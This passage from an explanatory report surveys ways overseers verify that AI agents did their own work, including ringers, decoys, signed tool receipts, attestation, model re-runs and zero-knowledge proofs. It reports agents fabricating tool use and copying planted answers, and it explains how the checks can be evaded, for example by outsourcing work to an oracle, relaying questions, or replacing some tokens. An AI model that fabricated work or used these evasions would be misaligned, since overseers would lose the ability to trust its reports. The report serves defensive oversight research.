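The method may need a strong watermark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which presents a rival technique, reports that Sander and colleagues' test failed to detect four copies of a benchmark with a moderate watermark. The test works best when the suspect model splits text into the same tokens as the model that rephrased the questions. Like the test based on question order, it needs access to the suspect model's predictions, whereas DyePack needs only the model's answers. A developer can evade the watermark test by rephrasing the questions again before training.

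### Ringers and skipped work

Check problems address a different kind of dishonesty, in which a worker claims credit for work that nobody did. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) studies this problem in projects that split a huge calculation among many people's computers. Suppose each computer must search a million possible passwords for one whose scrambled form matches a given target. Most computers will find nothing, so a cheat can report "nothing found" without searching.

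Golle and Mironov's solution is to plant ringers. The supervisor secretly picks some passwords from the worker's range, scrambles them and adds the results to the list of targets. The worker must report every password that matches any target. Scrambling is hard to reverse, so the worker can't tell which targets are ringers or find the matching passwords without doing the search.

If the worker skips a fraction f of the range, each randomly placed ringer has a 1 − f chance of falling in the part it searched. With r ringers:

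chance of catching the worker = 1 − (1 − f)ʳ

For f = 0.1 and r = 30, this is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

| Share skipped | 10 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The supervisor should also hide the number of ringers. A worker who knew there were 30 could stop after finding the last one, although on average that would save only about 3% of the search.

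An overseer could use the same method on an agent that has to read and label 1,000 documents, by labelling 30 of them beforehand. If the agent skips 10% of the documents but guesses half of those labels correctly, the chance of catching it falls to 79%. An agent that reads every document but mislabels 2% of them would still get at least one of the 30 wrong about 45% of the time, so the overseer has to allow for a normal number of errors before suspecting the agent of skipping work.

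### An accurate outside source passes every check

The calculation assumes that work the agent didn't do will be missing or wrong. If the agent sends every document to a forbidden model that labels them all correctly, it passes all 30 checks, and adding more checks wouldn't catch it. Researchers call such a model an oracle. Check problems test whether the answers are right, so they can't show who produced them.

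Researchers who run online surveys use simple check questions to catch people who aren't paying attention. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks, so a person who handed a survey to it would look like an unusually careful participant.

Other kinds of check may still work. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that an authenticity checker from Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Prolific's staff ran the study. With only 124 human surveys, the actual false-alarm rate could still be around 2%.

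A decoy can detect some use of a forbidden source if the overseer controls that source. On the chessboard task, the overseer could replace the banned solver with a copy that gives a distinctive wrong count. An agent that trusted the copy would submit that count, but one that used a different solver would still pass.

### Objections to decoys

Decoys can mislead honest people. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid instructions for language models in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He withdrew the rejection after finding an instruction in a second paper too. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers, but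 a reviewer who doesn't ask won't know this. An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping decoys inside a private sandbox, where only the agent will find them.

A shared benchmark is harder to protect. DyePack replaced a tenth of the test with marked questions in its experiments, and an outside evaluator using the published answers would score correct responses to those questions as wrong. Publishing a list of the marked questions would solve this, but dishonest developers could then remove them. The publisher could instead keep the list private and score every model itself. Watermarking questions by rephrasing them avoids false answers, but Sander and colleagues found that it made some questions less coherent.

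A capable agent may recognise that a decoy answer is wrong and ignore it. Decoys therefore work best on problems whose answers are hard to check. If the agent does reject the decoy, an access log can still show that it opened the planted file.

But agents don't always act on their suspicions. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tested ARTEX, an AI agent that attacks computer systems, on systems containing fake secrets. In 55 of 110 runs, the value extracted from its work was a fake. ARTEX reported the fake as genuine in 30 of these runs, questioned it in seven, and never recorded it in the other 18, where it appeared only in tool output. In one run, ARTEX identified a password as a decoy and then reported a planted key from the same file as real.

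An agent can also find a decoy innocently. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Gemini wrote that it had "accidentally read a test file", but it then used a value from the file. An overseer should look at what the agent did after finding the decoy. An agent that reports the file and solves the task independently has behaved well, even though the monitor recorded an access.

Some critics call the practice entrapment. Sarah Eaton, who studies academic integrity, used that word about fake exam-answer websites in The Markup's *A Network of Fake Test Answer Sites Is Trying to Incriminate Students* (2022). Merriam replied that he hadn't encouraged anyone to cheat and had only "set up a kind of camera". In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Douglas Portmore suggested telling students that decoys exist without saying where, so the decoys would discourage cheating as well as detect it.

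The objection is weaker when the aim is to measure an AI agent, since no student's degree is at stake. But planting an answer creates an opportunity to cheat that the original task may not have had. The rates in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* measure how often agents open a planted answer, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how many ordinary Terminal-Bench scores involved copying.

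## Proving which program or model ran

Decoys and check problems give indirect evidence of how an agent worked. An overseer could instead demand proof that a particular computation took place. On the chessboard task, the agent might have to prove that its own search program ran and printed 14,200. But the proof would still be valid if the agent first ran the banned solver, used its answer to find mistakes in the search program, and then ran the corrected program for the proof.

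For every method in this section, proving that a computation ran doesn't prove that the agent consulted nothing else, so the proof's value depends on how much of the agent's environment it covers.

### Signed tool receipts

Agents sometimes report work they didn't do. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it claimed to have done so on a MacBook Pro.

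The harness can contribute to fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 mostly older models reached a wrong result. The share of these runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. But the models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before calling the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which a commercial model made no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with another interface.

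A signed receipt can expose a tool call that never took place. The software that runs the tool records its name, fingerprints of its input and output, and the time, then signs the record with a key the model can't access. Without that key, the model can't produce a valid receipt for a result it invented.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested such a system on 1,800 scripted replies, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of misreported counts, and wrongly flagged 4% of honest replies. It added less than 15 milliseconds to each reply.

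Basu gives 91% as the overall detection rate, but the rates for the six kinds of falsehood average 87%, and there were equal numbers of each kind. The planted falsehoods may also be easier to find than real ones. Part of the system relies on the model to label its own claims as observed or inferred, and Basu acknowledges that a dishonest model could mislabel them.

Receipts are better suited to catching invented work than outsourced work. If the agent runs `python3 count.py` and the script secretly starts the banned solver, the receipt will correctly record only that the script ran and printed 14200. A complete set of receipts would reveal a direct call to a forbidden tool, but so would an honest transcript. The main advantage of receipts is that nobody can edit them without the key. If a contest entrant's own harness signs the receipts, the entrant has the key, so the tool's server should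 sign them instead.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can report which software they loaded. The overseer sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor calculates a hash of the loaded software and signs the hash and the random number together, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The overseer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old report.

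Attestation requires the overseer to trust the chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that it depends on the maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. Attestation also works only on particular hardware.

A report that the right program was loaded doesn't show what the program read. An approved Python interpreter can run a script that contains the solver's code, and an approved model can copy an answer from its prompt. Attestation is much more useful if it covers the whole sandbox, including the software that blocks the network and records system calls. An overseer who didn't run the test could then trust an entrant's logs, although the agent could still recall an answer from training.

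The overseer also has to connect the report to the answer. A company could keep one properly attested machine to answer these checks and do the real work on another. To prevent this, the attested software can create its own signing key, have the chip include that key in the report, and sign every answer with it.

### Running the model again

An overseer who has a copy of the stated model can run it on the same prompt and compare the results. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so the same model can give different replies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable next token, and produced 80 different replies.

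Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for these differences. When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a score. In many systems, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate them again. The check has five steps:

1. The provider, meaning whoever runs the model, agrees on a seed with the overseer and generates the text.
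2. The overseer puts the prompt and the finished text through a trusted copy of the model. This takes a single pass, which is faster than writing the text again.
3. At each position, the overseer adds the same random numbers to the scores and finds the token that the trusted copy would have chosen.
4. If the provider's token is the same, the difference is zero. Otherwise it is the gap between the two tokens' totals, up to a fixed maximum.
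5. The overseer averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 3.7 for "queens", 3.6 for "rooks" and 1.1 for "pawns". If the provider wrote "rooks", rounding could explain the difference of 0.1 from the highest total, but the difference of 2.6 for "pawns" would be much harder to explain.

In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the stated model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect). A milder form of compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues set the detectors to allow false alarms on 1% of honest batches. On one model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting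 when the honest runs came from different hardware.

The method detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens. The experiments didn't include text written by an entirely different model, but such text wouldn't follow the agreed seed either.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, compares the model's internal activity instead of its choice of tokens. The provider saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes, and the overseer recalculates them. A computer stores each activation as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart.

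Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, even on different hardware. Runs where the provider had secretly added instructions to the prompt had at least 67, and runs where it had used another model had at least 125. TOPLOC therefore made no mistakes in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing these results, so the error rate on new data could be higher.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work done on strangers' computers, which ran a model to help train it. The organisers could check the work up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it, and could save more time by checking only random batches.

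TOPLOC can miss text that another model wrote. A provider can have a small model write the reply, then run the reply through the large model and save the resulting activations, which will be genuine because the large model processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues describe such activation fingerprints as proof that the model could process the text, not that it wrote it. Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice of each token.

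Neither method detects help that arrives through the prompt. If a forbidden model's answer appears in a tool's output and the stated model copies it, the stated model did write the final text, and a faithful re-run will confirm this. The overseer would have to find the forbidden answer in the prompt.

Re-running the model can still help an overseer check a transcript that an entrant supplied, as on Terminal-Bench. If the entrant deleted an answer from the prompt, running the model on the edited transcript should give different activations and token choices from the original run. The overseer would need the model's weights or help from the company that has them. Ong and colleagues also warn that very small changes to a prompt are harder to detect.

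### Tests of a model's identity

Customers who buy access to a model usually have neither the seller's seed nor its activations. They can only compare the replies with those of the real model. Gao and colleagues developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collect replies to the same prompts from the seller and from a trusted copy, then measure how similar the replies are within each set and between the two. In simplified form:

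difference = average similarity within the seller's replies + average similarity within the trusted copy's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the seller uses the real model, the difference should be close to zero. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the overseer pools the replies, splits them at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave replies that differed from those of the original weights.

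A difference doesn't prove that the seller swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest sellers choose their own randomness settings, system prompts and software, usually without saying so. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested how well an audit using 80 replies could tell such changes from a substitution. The audit flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small changes in randomness. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the same model used a different level of reasoning effort, so a flag by itself is weak evidence of a substitution.

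Sellers can also substitute the model only some of the time. If a seller sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, an audit of 80 replies has about a 45% chance of containing no substituted replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a seller might recognise an auditor's prompts and use the real model only for those.

These tests need many replies, so they suit tasks such as those in *InferenceBench*, where an agent delivers a running model. They can't identify the source of a single short answer such as 14,200.

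### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a cryptographic proof to show an overseer that a particular model computed a reply, even if the overseer doesn't have the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights, and then sends a proof with each reply.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a provider says that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. The overseer can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether:

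A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 3n² steps, and if C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Language models consist largely of such multiplications. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks, so the overseer doesn't need the tables. A proof is zero-knowledge if it also reveals nothing about the private data, such as the weights.

Such proofs used to be impractically slow for long replies. Ong and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a larger model in a minute and a half. Much of this difference arises because the 2025 estimate multiplied the time for one token by 2,000, whereas Sable proves all the tokens together. Solberg puts Sable's speedup over zkLLM at 40 to 64 times per parameter and token.

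| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | 18.8 MB |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the others from Solberg. The tests used different hardware, so the times aren't directly comparable.

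Anthropic describes its FlashProve system in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is affordable for one disputed reply, but proving an agent test that used 100 million tokens would cost about $1,600 at the same rate, and more in practice because long prompts are more expensive.

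Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version had the same most probable next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights.

An overseer has to check what each proof covers. By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the model's most probable continuation of the preceding text. This shows very little about where the preceding text came from. Sable's proof covers every generated token, as well as the random choices and the decision to stop.

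Song proposes a method that needs less computation because it checks only random samples of the calculation, on the same principle as ringers. If half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss the fault is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a cheat who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have almost no chance of success. But a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a copied 14,200 would still be well within the limit, because the number takes up only a few tokens of a long reply.

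Song's design also hides system prompts, tool outputs and reasoning from the person checking the proof. If the harness put the answer in one of these, the proof would still be valid and the overseer wouldn't see the answer. Song says the system doesn't guarantee that tool outputs are true. The proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine did the calculation.

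### The relay problem

The mathematician John Conway described how a beginner could play two chess grandmasters by post without losing to both. She plays black in one game and white in the other, and answers each grandmaster with the other's moves. The grandmasters are effectively playing each other, so she either draws both games or wins one and loses the other.

An agent can relay an overseer's questions to a stronger model and return its replies. Follow-up questions don't help, because the agent can relay those too. For example, if the overseer asks how many chessboard solutions begin on each of the twelve squares in the first row, the stronger model can supply the counts. A seller does the same thing when it sends only the auditor's prompts to the real model.

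### Timed challenges

Cryptographers have tried to defeat relays by timing the replies. Stefan Brands and David Chaum's *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993) deals with devices such as electronic keys. A thief might relay a door's challenge to a key that is far away. To prevent this, the key first commits to a list of secret random bits. The door then sends random bits one at a time, and the key immediately answers 0 if the door's bit equals the next secret bit and 1 if it doesn't. Afterwards, the key reveals its list and signs the whole exchange.

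A thief standing at the door can't wait for an answer from the distant key, because it would arrive too late, so the thief has to guess. Each guess is right half the time, which makes the chance of guessing 20 answers in a row about one in a million. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each extra nanosecond allowed for the round trip means the key can be 15 centimetres further away.

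The method assumes that the key can respond almost instantly and that its owner is honest. A dishonest owner could give the secret bits to an accomplice at the door and sign the exchange from far away, and Brands and Chaum's protocol doesn't prevent this. An agent that outsources its work is like the dishonest owner.

Model replies are also far too slow for this kind of timing. In Solberg's test of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the first token took 1.24 seconds and each later one about 36 milliseconds. A round trip to a data centre might add 50 milliseconds, less than the model needs for two tokens, so a faster helper could easily make up the delay.

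Pioneer, a system that Arvind Seshadri and colleagues published in 2005, uses timing to check software on a computer without a special chip. The overseer sends a random number, and the computer uses it to calculate a checksum over the checking program. The program is written so tightly that changing it to hide tampering should slow it measurably. The overseer accepts the result only if it is correct and arrives on time.

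Pioneer assumes that the overseer knows the exact processor, that nobody can write a faster version of the program, and that the computer can't contact a faster machine during the check. An agent with internet access can break the last assumption by sending the challenge to a faster machine. An evaluator who controls the sandbox can cut off the network, but can usually also inspect the software directly, so the timing check adds little.

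### Making the helper untrustworthy

Another approach is to make it risky to hand work to others. Bitcoin miners compete to solve computing puzzles for a reward, and many join pools, where members search for solutions and an operator collects and shares the rewards. Andrew Miller and colleagues wanted to discourage pools because pools concentrate control of the currency. Their *Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles to Discourage Bitcoin Mining Coalitions* (2015) describes a puzzle that requires secret data at every attempt. Anyone with enough of that data to search efficiently can also redirect the reward to themselves. In the stronger version, a zero-knowledge proof hides which solution won, so the operator can't tell which member stole the reward.

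An operator who can't trust the members has good reason not to give them the work. This deterrent depends on a reward worth stealing and a helper who might steal it. A constraint solver won't steal it, and neither will a commercial model that answers a question about queens. An operator who owns all the computers doesn't risk theft either.

Ordinary tasks also don't require a secret, as the puzzle does. Miller and colleagues could build the secret into every attempt because they designed the puzzle, but anyone can count chessboard solutions or repair a bug without a private key. If an overseer gave the agent a key to sign its final answer, the agent could get the answer from a helper and sign it without sharing the key.
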